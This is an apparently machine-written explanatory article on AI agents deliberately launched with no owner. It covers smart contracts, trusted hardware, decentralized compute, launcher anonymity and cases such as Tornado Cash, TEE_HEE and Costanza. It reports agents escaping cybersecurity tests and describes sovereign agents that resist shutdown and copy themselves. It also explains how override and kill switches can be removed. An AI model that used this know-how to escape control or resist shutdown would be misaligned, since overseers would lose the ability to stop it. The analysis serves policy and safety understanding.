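# AI agents deliberately designed to have no owner

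## What it means for an AI agent to have no owner

An ownerless AI agent is a program that somebody builds and starts, then deliberately gives up control of, so that nobody is accountable for what it does or able to stop it. The person or group that does this is its launcher. Parts of the idea are older than AI agents. Programmers have for years put programs on blockchains that even they can't change afterwards, and people have long run websites anonymously. With an AI model, the program can also find work, spend money and change its methods after the launcher has gone.

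In 2026, academics, policy writers and a Washington think tank wrote about agents of roughly this kind, using overlapping names ("sovereign", "self-sovereign", "feral"). Most of those names refer to how hard an agent is to stop, which is a separate matter from who launched it and who gets its money.

### The agent and its parts

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools over many steps. An agent asked to sell a used car, for example, might write the advertisement, post it, answer buyers and arrange payment, deciding each step as it goes. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, includes "minimal human oversight" in its definition of an agent and notes that long unsupervised runs are becoming common.

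The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer produces by training. The weights do nothing until a computer runs them, which takes a lot of computing power and electricity. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy in Hyperdimensional, regards this running cost as the only built-in limit on how far agents can multiply, whereas running another copy of most other software costs almost nothing. Either someone has to keep paying, or the agent has to earn the money itself. If the agent uses a model that a company offers over the internet, the company can cut off the customer's access, but anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights.

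A private key is a secret number that lets its holder spend from a cryptocurrency address or act under a digital identity. The network checks only this number, so a program that has the key can pay and receive money without a bank account or a passport. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat wallets controlled by such keys as necessary for agents that operate across borders without a sponsor. However, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues that AI systems lack legal personality and so can neither hold property nor bear responsibility, which would mean that an agent can spend money it cannot legally own.

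A blockchain is a record that many independent machines keep in agreement with one another. A smart contract is a program that these machines store and run, and it can hold and send cryptocurrency. According to Hu and Rong (2026) in *Sovereign Agents*, nobody can change or end a smart contract after its release, not even its author, unless the author wrote that power into the code. The author can attach this power to an admin key, a private key that lets its holder change or pause the contract. A contract that nobody can alter or remove is immutable. Smart contracts follow fixed rules and make no choices, so an agent may use one to protect its money while its AI model runs elsewhere, on rented machines or inside sealed hardware.

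### Four links between launcher and agent

Ownership usually bundles several things together. The owner of a car has her name in the register, holds the keys, gets the use of the car and pays when she drives it into somebody's fence. With an AI agent these can come apart, so it helps to treat them as four links:

- Identity: who launched the agent, and whether anyone can find out.
- Control: who can override it, which means stop or change it without anyone else's consent.
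- Benefit: who receives its proceeds.
- Legal responsibility: who answers for it.

An agent is ownerless if its launcher has deliberately cut some or all of these links. Legal responsibility is the only link a launcher cannot cut unilaterally. Launchers can hide their names, destroy a key or send the proceeds elsewhere, but a court decides whether they still owe damages. In practice, launchers cut one of the other links and hope that doing so also ends their legal responsibility.

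Cutting one link can also weaken another. Qu and colleagues describe three ways of dividing the money when an agent makes copies of itself. If all the copies share one wallet with the developer, the developer profits directly and can cut off the agents' funds by withdrawing the money, and so keeps both benefit and control. If each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns, the developer has neither. In the third arrangement, each copy has a private wallet and, above a certain balance, passes part of the surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer, as a kind of tax. This gives the developer an income without control over the agent's working funds. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers gain from them. If they are right, early agents will mostly keep the benefit link, and investigators may be able to trace the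 regular payments to the developer.

### Five test cases

Suppose, in each case below, that the agent has done some damage and the injured party wants it stopped and wants compensation.

| Case | Identity | Control | Benefit | Legal responsibility | Ownerless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner hides | Cut | Intact | Intact | Intact, but hard to enforce | In one respect |
| The owner never looks at it | Intact | Intact, unused | Intact | Intact | No |
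| The owner has died | Intact | Gone, if nobody else has the key | Gone | Unclear | No, unless the owner planned it |
| It escaped from a company | Intact | Weakened or gone | None to speak of | Open to dispute | No |
| The launcher destroyed the only admin key | Intact or cut | Cut, as far as the contract goes | Possibly intact | Open to dispute | Yes |

An agent whose owner is merely hidden is ownerless only in a loose sense. Someone who runs a fraud through an agent under a false name can still switch it off, still collects the money and still owes the victims, who don't know whom to sue. If the police find this person, they have also found a way to stop the agent. Finding the launcher doesn't give them that if the launcher has given up control. It therefore helps to specify each time which link to the agent the launcher has cut, such as control, income, liability or known identity.

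Neglecting an agent does not end a person's ownership of it. A man who starts a trading agent and forgets about it still has the password, and the profits still arrive in his account. He still owns the agent, even if it is highly autonomous in the sense that it makes every decision itself.

Agents whose owners die or disappear are harder to classify. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents on blockchains, lists three ways an owner can vanish: a person dies, a person loses the keys, or an online collective that owns the agent dissolves because its members stop caring. Nothing on the blockchain marks the change, and the agent keeps trading and paying its bills. It can go bankrupt, but anyone who sends it money can restart it, even decades later. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral", after domestic animals that have gone wild. To someone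 harmed by a feral agent, it may look exactly like one that was released deliberately, but it falls outside the definition because nobody chose to leave it without an owner. If an owner foresaw her death and made sure that no heir would find the key, her agent would meet the definition.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that agents in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their testing environment, reached the open web and exploited a weakness at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Jung, Avin and Strait, 2026, *AI agents could break the open web*). Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that the weights never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have cut the power as a last resort. Had the agents copied themselves elsewhere, OpenAI would have lost control of them against its wishes, and they would still have been identified as OpenAI's.

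The remaining case is the launcher who destroys the only admin key. Suppose a programmer publishes, under her own name, a contract that holds an agent's money and sends her a tenth of its income for ever, and then wipes the key. She is still publicly linked to the agent and still earns money from it, but she can no longer use the key to stop it, even if a court orders her to. Unless she can prove that she kept no copy of the key, however, outsiders have only her word for it. The key also controlled only the contract, which may not be the whole agent. If the model runs on somebody's server, the operator of that server can still switch it off.

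### What other writers call such agents

Hu and Rong distinguish autonomy in the ordinary sense, which is acting without step-by-step instructions, from "agentic sovereignty", which is an agent's capacity to persist, act and control resources when no single party can override it. They trace this capacity to the systems the agent runs on. Unlike a state's sovereignty, which depends on laws and recognition by other states, an agent's would depend on cryptography and on machines spread among many operators. An agent can be more or less sovereign, depending on how well those systems resist interference.

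Two of their examples show the difference between autonomy and sovereignty. Truth Terminal, an AI that Andy Ayrey created as performance art, ran a social media account and obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. It had considerable autonomy, and its maker is publicly known. Hu and Rong report that on Spore.fun, a platform where agents issue their own digital tokens to raise money and then spawn further agents, even the deployer cannot terminate an agent alone. Sovereignty in this sense requires that the launcher has no override, but the launcher can be publicly known and paid. Hu and Fangting describe the normal sovereign agent as one whose human principal holds the owner keys, sets the objective and takes the surplus, which is slightly at odds with the idea that nobody can override it. They reserve "principal-less" for the agent whose human has gone and "self-sovereign"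 for the agent that has become its own principal.

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- Operational independence: it performs tasks without a human watching in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it acquires and spends enough money or computing credit to keep itself running, without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
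- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when circumstances change.

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence for AI agents. At the first, an agent uses tools but runs on its sponsor's accounts, so revoking a password shuts it down. At the second, it pays for itself but still depends on a particular host. At the third, it spreads copies of itself across several hosts. At the fourth, it also rewrites its own methods. They call this last level "launch-and-detach", meaning that the agent keeps running regardless of what its developer now intends.

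The four properties don't cover the launcher's name or who gets the profits, and Qu and colleagues expressly allow for agents that people deploy to enrich themselves. So a self-sovereign agent can have a known and well-paid launcher. Conversely, an agent could be ownerless without ever earning money if its launcher left it a large sum, wiped the key and disappeared.

Ball borrows the four properties and distinguishes "sovereign" agents from "rogue" ones. OpenAI's agents in July were rogue, since they acted without any human's knowledge or approval, but they were not sovereign, because they stayed on OpenAI's computers and did not try to survive a shutdown. A sovereign agent might do lawful work for pay and never go rogue. Ball says that sovereign agents will have no human "owner", meaning that their weights will not sit in any single place where a human could shut them down. "Owner" here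 again refers to the control link. Qu and colleagues' original definition of operational independence requires only that an agent work unsupervised, but Ball takes it to mean that the agent can decide what it wants to do.

Research on cryptocurrency and AI also uses the label "unstoppable autonomous agents." The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of academic and industry researchers, surveyed that field in June 2026. "Unstoppable" refers to control, and to whether outsiders can take a system down by stopping it or putting it out of practical use. A programmer can still sign an unstoppable program with her own name. The University of Bern's *Crypto x AI, AI x CRYPTO*, which announces the survey, quotes its co-editor Ari Juels on a difficulty with combining the two technologies. Juels calls crypto a "hard" technology because its programs enforce unambiguous results,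 and AI a "soft" one because nobody fully understands its models or can fully trust them. Someone who launches an agent and permanently fixes it in place gives up the chance to correct it.

### The reasoning in seven premises

Why would anyone do this? A launcher who expects an ownerless agent to put them beyond the reach of the law, and the agent beyond the reach of everybody, is relying on something like the following:

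1. A launcher can give up control for good, leaving no spare key and no back door.
2. The launcher can stay unidentified, both at the launch and in the years after it.
3. Nobody else can stop the agent, whether a hosting company, a government or a rival.
4. The agent can pay its own way once the launcher's money runs out.
5. A person without control is not liable for what the agent does.
6. Nothing remains for the law to act against: no defendant, no property to seize, no company to fine.
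7. The launcher still gets what they wanted, in money or in some other form.

Few launchers would need all seven. Anonymity and lack of control are separate ways to avoid liability. An anonymous launcher may be fully liable legally but relies on nobody finding out whom to sue, and one mistake years later can reveal who they are. A launcher who has given up control can be publicly known, because their defence is that nobody should answer for what they cannot stop. That defence fails if courts look at the decision to release the agent, which the launcher did control, instead of at what happened later.

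The two routes can conflict. Someone who keeps a secret key in order to correct the agent also keeps evidence of a connection with it, while someone who gives up the key can no longer stop the agent if it starts to expose them. The last premise also causes trouble for a launcher who wants money, since the proceeds have to reach them somehow. A launcher who only wants the agent to exist, as an artwork or a political gesture, does not have this problem.

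### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until recently most of this was a thought experiment, because agents could not run for long without help. Ball now thinks the leading AI systems may already have the abilities on Qu and colleagues' list. He also writes in Hyperdimensional that he has met people, some with considerable resources, who told him they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some see it as performance art, and others are convinced that computation can never be unsafe. This is one writer's account of private conversations with unnamed people, but it is direct testimony that some people want to release such agents.

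Meanwhile, the law was moving toward measures that assume someone is responsible for an AI agent. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, while experts doubted that US law covers rogue agents at all. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, one of several bills mentioned in *AI models are escaping their cages* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). An ownerless agent may leave no one to sue and no one able to use a kill switch.

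Around the start of November, CNAS published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. The report defines sovereign agents as agents that operate outside human control and pursue their own survival indefinitely, with goals that change along the way. It calls agents "persistent" if they are out of control but still working towards a fixed goal. Its central warning is that "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." This quotation comes from Hermes (2026), *Guilty On Two Counts*, a machine-written blog post, so it warrants some caution. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) put the argument more simply, describing agents that never stop as the next big risk, more than agents that go rogue on a task.

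According to Hermes, the report lists seven capabilities. An agent is minimally sovereign if it can do two of these: keep itself hosted and revise its own directives. The other five are acquiring resources, growing a distributed population, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and self-improvement. As evidence, the report cites the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped during cybersecurity tests and attacked real systems. Those episodes were short and had fixed goals, so by the report's definitions they were persistent at most, and none of them shows an agent supporting itself for months.

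Nobody at those companies wanted the agents to get out, either. Someone who releases an agent on purpose has an easier task in one respect, because the agent doesn't have to break out of anything. It may not have to revise its directives either, since a fraudster or a campaigner would probably prefer an agent that keeps its original goal. Such an agent would be persistent in the report's vocabulary, but there would still be nobody in charge of it. One of CNAS's recommendations, which Hermes quotes, is that Congress make those who release sovereign agents liable for the harm that follows, but a court would have to identify those people before it could apply such a law.

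## How a launcher gives up control for good

A launcher can permanently give up control of a smart contract, and anyone can confirm this from the public record. But an AI model is far too large to run inside a contract, so an agent has to make its decisions on a computer that somebody owns. Special hardware can lock the launcher out of the program on that computer, but the evidence for this is weaker than for a contract, and whoever runs the machine can still switch it off.

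### Why a contract without an admin key cannot change

When a developer publishes a smart contract on Ethereum, a major blockchain, the network stores the code at a new address. The machines that check transactions, run by operators called validators, all run that same code. If one operator altered their copy, its results would differ from everyone else's and the network would ignore them.

Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, explains that whoever holds the private key to a person's address controls the money there, but only the code controls money at a contract's address.

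If a contract's code gives its developer the power to change it, the developer can still give that power up. The contract records which address holds the power, and the developer can transfer the power to the "zero address", a placeholder that has no private key. Nobody can sign for that address, so nobody can use the power or hand it back. Anyone can see the transfer on the blockchain, whereas a developer who wipes an admin key is asking outsiders to trust that no copy exists.

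The guarantee depends on the network. Hu and Rong note that a supermajority of validators could still agree to change or halt a contract. That would take a great many people, and the launcher has no special say among them.

### What Tornado Cash made permanent

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools cryptocurrency so that payers and recipients are hard to match. Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who learns that an address belongs to a person can see every payment made to or from it. The operators of older mixers such as Blender.io controlled customers' money while they mixed it, then paid it out. Tornado Cash instead uses smart contracts called pools, each of which accepts a single fixed amount, such as 1 ether or 100 ether.

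A depositor's computer generates a long secret number, called a note, and sends the pool the money with an encoded version of the note. The pool adds the encoded note to a public list. To withdraw to a different address, the user sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the pool check mathematically that the user knows the secret note behind one of the entries on the list without learning anything else, including which entry it is. The user also sends an encoded part of the note, which the pool stores so that nobody can withdraw the same deposit twice.

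The verifier is the part of the pool that checks these proofs. Anyone able to replace it controls the pool, because they could install a verifier that accepts false proofs and then take all the money. According to CoinDesk's *Developers of Ethereum Privacy Tool Tornado Cash Smash Their Keys* (2020), the developers kept control over users' money from the launch in August 2019 through a wallet that needed several people's signatures.

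They gave this up in May 2020, in two steps. The first was a public "ceremony" to generate the data that the proofs rely on. Anyone who knew all the secrets behind that data could forge proofs, so many people each contributed a secret, which they were supposed to destroy afterwards. There were 1,114 contributions, 664 of them anonymous, according to L2BEAT's *Tornado Cash*, and a forger would need every participant to collude. The second step came on 18 May, when the developers installed the new verifier in the pools and made it permanent by transferring the "operator" role, which had the power to replace it, to the zero address.

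The old operator address kept its powers over some other contracts, so CoinDesk's headline about the developers smashing their keys isn't quite accurate. Coin Center's list of the contracts that the US Treasury sanctioned in August 2022 includes twenty immutable pools. The developers had revoked the operator role in twelve of these and had never included it in the other eight. Ten outdated contracts still had an operator. In one, the operator could only switch the contract on or off, and another was open to general updates. In the remaining eight, the operator could still replace the verifier. Most of those eight had never had a user, and Coin Center thinks the developers probably overlooked them in May 2020.

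Coin Center later sued the Treasury over the sanctions, so it had an interest in showing that nobody controlled the pools, but anyone can check its list of each contract's status against the blockchain. A US appeals court took the same view, and Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) quotes its finding that the immutable contracts cannot be owned.

Several things around the pools stayed changeable. People who hold a token called TORN can vote to change:

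- the official version of the website
- the router, a contract that directs deposits to the current pools
- the list of relayers, who submit withdrawals on users' behalf for a fee
- the TORN token itself.

According to L2BEAT, anyone with 1,000 TORN locked in the voting contract can make a proposal. To pass, it needs a simple majority and at least 100,000 TORN in a vote lasting five days. An accepted proposal waits two more days before anyone can put it into effect.

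These votes have gone badly wrong. L2BEAT reports that malicious updates to the website have passed, and a compromised website can steal money from people who deposit through it. RareSkills' *Introduction to Tornado Cash* describes a separate attack in which somebody passed a proposal that gave them a majority of the voting tokens, and with it control of the voting system. The attacker then handed back control and kept a relatively small amount. Neither kind of attack could alter the pools. As of October 2026, L2BEAT had recorded no change to the critical contracts since 18 May 2020. The token holders were voting at that time on whether to reward someone for taking down a fraudulent website.

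### Why the model has to run somewhere else

A Tornado Cash pool makes no choices and runs only when a user calls it, whereas an agent needs a model to choose its actions. Running that model inside a contract would be extremely expensive because every validator repeats every computation. Users pay a fee, called gas, which limits how much computation they can request. According to IC3's survey of cryptocurrency and AI, computing on a blockchain can cost several orders of magnitude more than computing in the cloud. Everything in an ordinary contract is also public by default, so an agent could not keep a password or private key secret there.

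A contract can still act on results computed by someone else if it has a reason to trust them. One option is a mathematical proof that the model produced the answer. In one test the survey cites, generating such a proof took about a minute for a neural network with 18 million parameters. A 70-billion-parameter language model is nearly 4,000 times larger. Another option is to split the work among several parties, none of whom can see the others' data. In the best system of this kind that the survey cites, a 7-billion-parameter model takes about five minutes per token, roughly a word fragment.

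Sealed hardware is far faster. In tests on Nvidia's chips, it slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7% and barely slowed a 70-billion-parameter one. For now it is the only practical way to run a capable model so that even the machine's operator cannot interfere with it.

### What a trusted execution environment adds

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor. Normally, the operating system and its administrator can read and change any program on a computer. A TEE is designed to prevent them from doing this to a program inside it, although they can still stop the program.

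A launcher can therefore start a program that creates its own private key inside the TEE. The program releases the matching address so that people can send the agent money, but the key stays inside and the launcher never sees it. The program can also replace a password the launcher knows with one it generates itself. This avoids relying on the launcher to forget the password, which people can't do on demand or prove they have done.

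Outsiders still need evidence that any of this happened. A TEE provides it through remote attestation, a signed statement of which code is running. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program does, and signs it with a signature that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can independently compute the hash from the published source code, and if it matches the signed one, the sealed program is the published one.

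Attestation does not show that the program is harmless, or even that the launcher has given up control of it. A program with a hidden command for its launcher would still produce a valid attestation, so somebody has to read the code. Attestation also covers only what runs inside the TEE, so if the agent sends its questions to a model elsewhere, it does not show how that model produces its answers.

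The outsider also has to trust the manufacturer. The IC3 survey points out that nothing in the design would stop a manufacturer from colluding with a spy agency to produce valid attestations for a fake TEE. Today's server TEEs are mainly built to keep out other software, and people with physical access to the machine have broken into them. A launcher who keeps the machine at home therefore offers weaker evidence of having given up control than one who rents it in a guarded data centre.

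### What a decentralized compute network adds

With a TEE alone, the agent is still on one machine, and one person can unplug it. A decentralized compute network is a marketplace where many independent owners rent out their machines, usually for cryptocurrency. Smart contracts assign the jobs and pay for them. Networks such as io.net and Render offer graphics processors, the chips that AI models mostly run on. Phala's network combines such a marketplace with TEEs, so the owners cannot see what their machines are doing.

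*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an agent runs in one company's cloud and calls another company's model, so an account ban can halt it at once. An agent that runs an open-weight model on rented machines avoids that risk. Each machine's owner can still refuse to run it, but the agent may find another host.

According to the survey, small jobs, including running an already trained model, should be cheaper on these networks than in a conventional cloud. Very large jobs may run less well because the machines communicate over the public internet. The survey also reports that there is not yet enough data to compare costs properly.

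If an agent's private key exists in only one TEE, the key is lost when that machine fails, and the agent's money becomes unreachable. To survive, the agent needs a way to pass the key to another TEE, with rules about which programs may receive it. If the launcher can change those rules, they can have the key delivered to their own program, so they haven't given up control. But if nobody can change the rules, any mistakes in them can't be fixed.

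### Six layers and infrastructural hardness

Hu and Rong describe the systems beneath such an agent as six layers. They argue that an agent's resistance to being overridden comes from all six layers together.

| Layer | What it does for the agent | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Carries data through cables, wireless links and data centres, with many alternative routes | Telecommunications companies, under national law |
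| Internet protocol | Routes traffic around a broken or blocked connection | Internet providers, using common standards |
| Blockchain | Keeps contracts and balances in place | Validators in many countries |
| Decentralized compute | Finds and pays machines to run the program | Independent machine owners |
| TEE | Keeps the program and its keys out of the host's reach | A chip manufacturer designs it and a machine owner hosts it |
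| Agent | Holds the model, its memory and the private keys, and makes the decisions | Nobody, if the launcher has given up control |

"Infrastructural hardness" is their term for how strongly these systems resist collapse or interference by any single party. They name six properties that contribute to it:

- Decentralization of execution: how many machines run the program, and how widely they are spread.
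- Cryptographic self-custody: whether the agent alone controls its keys, passwords and assets.
- Protocol-mediated governance: whether changes need the agreement of many parties or one party can make them alone.
- Economic resilience: whether the agent has the resources to continue if a provider drops out.
- Code immutability: whether anyone can modify the program after its release.
- Path dependency: how far past choices restrict later changes.

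Tornado Cash's pools do well on most of these. Their code is immutable and thousands of machines run it. Path dependency is also high, which can be a drawback. If somebody found a way to forge proofs, nobody could install a better verifier in the existing pools. Tornado Cash also suggests that governance by vote is a weaker safeguard than it looks. A vote prevents any one party from making changes only as long as no party has most of the votes, and an attacker gained a majority in Tornado Cash.

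Hu and Rong do not offer a way to measure these properties or add them up, and a total might mislead. By their account, every layer protects an agent, but the agent is vulnerable to a failure at any one of them. A strong blockchain won't keep an agent running if another layer it needs fails. Truth Terminal, the performance-art AI, had its money in Bitcoin but reached its public through an account that Twitter could suspend.

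An agent can also be protected from override in just one matter. Hu and Rong give the example of Freysa, an experimental agent that guarded a prize fund. People could try to persuade Freysa to pay out, but they could not overrule its decisions about the money.

### Three agents that people built

People from Nous Research, Teleport and Flashbots built the agent TEE_HEE in 2024 to try to prove that no human was behind an AI's social media account. Truth Terminal's followers could not tell whether Andy Ayrey was writing or choosing its posts, because he had access to the account. TEE_HEE ran in a TEE, posted on X every 30 minutes and could send and receive ether. The program inside the TEE took over the X account by changing its password to one that no human had seen. It immediately produced an attestation containing the account's name, so that followers could check which program had taken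 over the account. The key to the agent's wallet also came from inside the TEE.

TEE_HEE's makers kept two forms of control over it. Seven days after the launch, the program would reveal the account's password to its administrator, who could then recover the account or pass it to another AI. Until then, the makers could not post as TEE_HEE or alter the program, but they could unplug it at any time because it ran on a single machine. X could also suspend the account. The model itself ran outside the TEE, and the agent reached it through a company called OpenRouter, which the makers explicitly relied on to handle the agent's questions faithfully. TEE_HEE therefore showed that a launcher can give up the power to speak for an agent for a week, in a way others can check, but it did not show that a launcher can give up the power to stop one, and its makers did not claim that it did.

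Spore.fun, the platform whose agents issue tokens and create successors, goes further. The agents keep their private keys in TEEs on Phala's network, and smart contracts on the Solana blockchain coordinate them. Hu and Rong call this a "near-maximally sovereign configuration" and write that the original developers can neither terminate an agent after deployment nor access its keys. If so, the developers gave up their override for good, without a recovery date like TEE_HEE's. However, Hu and Rong are describing the design, not reporting a test in which somebody tried to shut an agent down. Each owner of a Phala machine could still stop whatever ran on it, and an agent would last only as long as somebody was willing to host it. Because agents create successors, anyone who wanted to end a whole line would have to deal with each agent separately.

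Andrew Russell built Costanza (2026), a charitable agent, partly as a warning. Its permanent part is a smart contract on the Base blockchain that holds the money and pays someone to run the model whenever a decision is needed. According to AInauten's *Show HN*, which summarises Russell's announcement, the contract offers a payment in each round, and people compete to do the job for the lowest price. The winner runs an open-weight model, Hermes 4 70B, on a processor and graphics chip that both have sealed areas, then submits the model's decision with an attestation. The contract checks the attestation, carries out the decision and pays the winner.

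This removes TEE_HEE's weak point, because there is no particular machine to unplug. The person running the model cannot change the decision without invalidating the attestation. They can fail to deliver it, but someone else can take the job in the next round. If nobody does, the agent makes no decisions, but its money stays in the contract. The model can only donate, invest, adjust referral commissions or do nothing, so it could not, for instance, start sending threats, even if nobody can stop it.

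Russell announced that Costanza can't be turned off. Whether Russell can still turn it off depends on the permissions in the contract, above all the permission to change which program and kinds of chip the contract accepts. Anyone with that permission, including Russell, can substitute a different model, and so can override the agent for as long as they hold it. If nobody has it, the agent may stop working when the chips go out of production, or become easy to hijack when somebody finds a flaw in them.

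### When control only appears to be gone

People in the industry often greatly overstate how independent their agents are. A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent pay without asking a human each time, which the IC3 survey calls automation, but the operator can still shut down the server the agent runs on. Companies that sell these wallets say that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it can then earn and spend for itself, a claim the survey lists among the field's misconceptions. Automation doesn't require a blockchain, since ordinary financial services also accept instructions from programs.

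Even when part of a system is immutable, people may still control other parts that the system needs. Tornado Cash had some forgotten operator roles, a website that changes by vote, and token holders who could lose their majority to an attacker. TEE_HEE depended on an X account. An outsider who reads that an agent is "unstoppable" would need to check each such part separately, and the information is often not public.

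*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examines agents whose promoters claim that the agents invest money by themselves. Zhao is at IC3, and the other two work for Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investor. The three researchers began with more than 1,900 projects that two databases had tagged as AI, covering roughly October 2024 to late 2025. Of these, 1,035 presented themselves as using AI for trading or investment on blockchains. The researchers studied ten of the 1,035 closely, favouring the largest of each type, and interviewed the core teams behind ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol, two popular systems for building agents.

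Only three of the ten agents actively traded with pooled money. Two followed passive strategies, such as moving deposits to wherever they earned more interest, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten had public blockchain addresses, so anyone could see their transactions, but Yu and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had started a transaction or a person had signed it by hand. People had launched over 17,000 agents on the Virtuals platform, but the Virtuals team said that few of them carried out advanced tasks on their own. The ElizaOS team said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

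The sample is small, and Yu and colleagues do not claim that it represents the other 1,890 or so projects. The interviews are more persuasive, since both teams had strong commercial reasons to say the opposite. The models of late 2025 are well behind today's, so the remark about trading skill may be out of date. It is still difficult to tell an agent's transactions from a human's, because that difficulty does not depend on the quality of the model.

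Such claims involved a lot of money. At their peak, tokens linked to investment agents were worth more than $3 billion in total. The token of one agent, Axelrod, reached a market value of $22.7 million, while the funds the agent managed never exceeded $2,244. Yu and colleagues also followed 11 projects on Solana and calculated the gains and losses of 925,323 token holders from daily balances and prices. By the end of February 2026, the holders had lost a combined $191.7 million, although the projects' treasuries were still about $34 million ahead on paper. Among the holders who made money, the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains. The method has flaws, such as treating a gift of tokens as a purchase, but the tokens had fallen an average of 93% from their highest prices.

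None of this measures who could override the agents. A launcher might fully control an agent that trades all day but have no control over one that only gives advice. These findings do show that a launcher can profit from saying an agent runs itself, and that blockchain records alone are not enough to expose a false claim. Yu and colleagues therefore want agents to let outsiders verify what starts each transaction. Attestation like TEE_HEE's could provide some of that evidence, but the researchers could not verify it for any of the ten projects they examined.

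## Whether the launcher can stay unidentified

Some launchers may never be found, but none can know this at launch. A launcher has to give up an admin key only once but must stay anonymous for years, and records older than the agent can reveal who they are. Avoiding further contact with the agent gives investigators fewer new clues but doesn't remove the existing ones.

### Hidden owners and absent owners

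An agent has a hidden owner if somebody still controls it or takes its proceeds but outsiders don't know who. It has an absent owner if nobody does either any more. The newsletter AI Frontiers mentions both possibilities. A malicious person might deploy agents and conceal who launched them, or AIs without a human principal might try to run themselves on poorly monitored machines.

A hidden owner can still switch the agent off if the police find them. If the agent has no owner, the police can at most find the launcher, who may also be hidden. An agent would have no owner and a hidden launcher if somebody released it under a false name, destroyed the only key and never returned.

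A victim often can't tell which kind of agent they are dealing with, since neither kind carries a name. They may not even know which agent did the damage. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AIs have no bodies, can copy, split and merge, and often consist of several instances built on different models. For these reasons, they want the law to require ways of identifying AIs.

### Why anonymity has to last

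A launcher can leave traces at four stages:

- Writing the code. Programmers reuse their own work and have recognisable habits, and the sites where they store code keep records of who uploaded it.
- Paying for the first computing power. An agent can't earn anything before it runs, so somebody has to pay for it to start, and the seller has a record of the payment.
- Publishing. An agent that deals with the public usually needs a website or an account, and somebody has to register it.
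- Later contact. Every login, correction or withdrawal of money creates another record.

A single mistake at any stage can expose the launcher, and the risk accumulates over time. If, for illustration, a launcher had a 5% chance of exposure each year, the chance of staying hidden would be about 60% over ten years (0.95^10) and about 36% over twenty. The real risk varies, falling as companies delete old records and rising as leaks and better tracing methods reveal others, but it doesn't reach zero while useful records survive.

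A launcher who uses a blockchain to give up control leaves a public record that lasts as long as the blockchain does. The record that shows the transfer of an admin power to the zero address also shows which address paid to create the contract and where that address got its money, which may help identify the launcher. Mixers exist partly to hide such connections, but they have operators too.

### Anonymous hosting as a precedent

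People who ran illegal websites faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because a website has to run on somebody's machine. An ordinary hosting company may take a site down after a complaint, or give the customer's name to the police. Criminals pay "bulletproof" hosting companies to ignore complaints and court orders. Customers of these companies have included ransomware gangs, who lock victims' data and demand payment, and people who spread programs that steal bank passwords.

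The host protects the customer for as long as it stays in business and keeps quiet. The host is more exposed, since it has to find customers, collect their money and rent equipment from other companies. Mihai Ionut Paunescu, a Romanian, leased servers from legitimate providers and rented them to criminals, including the people behind Gozi, a program that stole bank passwords. Romanian police arrested him in 2012, and he later went free. In 2021 Colombian police arrested him at Bogotá airport, and in June 2023 a federal court in New York sentenced him to three years in prison.

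Governments can also act against a host whose operators they can't arrest. On 11 February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company, for renting servers to members of the LockBit ransomware gang. The US Treasury named two Russians as its administrators, ending their anonymity. The sanctions barred Americans from doing business with them or the company, and the next day Dutch police took 127 servers in Amsterdam offline. Customers who had relied on the company's silence then had to worry that data on those servers might identify them.

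### How investigators reached Bitcoin Fog

Bitcoin Fog was a mixer that opened in 2011 and held customers' money while mixing it. The government estimated that it processed about $336 million in bitcoin, including $78 million related to online black markets such as Silk Road. Police arrested Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish citizen, at Los Angeles airport in April 2021, about ten years after the launch. A jury convicted him in March 2024 of conspiracy to launder money and of running an unlicensed money transmitter, and the court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison.

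After the verdict, the Department of Justice credited agents who had painstakingly traced bitcoin through the blockchain. However, *Sterlingov Appeal*, L33tz and Baydakova's article on the May 2026 appeal hearing, reports that much of the argument over Sterlingov's identity concerned more ordinary records. The Rage, which published the article, is plainly sympathetic to the defence, but the article sets out the evidence from both sides.

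Part of the evidence was an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Somebody used one address to log in to an account in Sterlingov's own name at Liberty Reserve, a defunct digital currency service. The same address was also used to log in to accounts that had done business with Bitcoin Fog, both at Liberty Reserve and at the early bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. Some of these logins were only a minute apart. On one occasion somebody logged in to Sterlingov's account, then to one linked to Bitcoin Fog, then to Sterlingov's again, which the prosecutor called "sandwiching".

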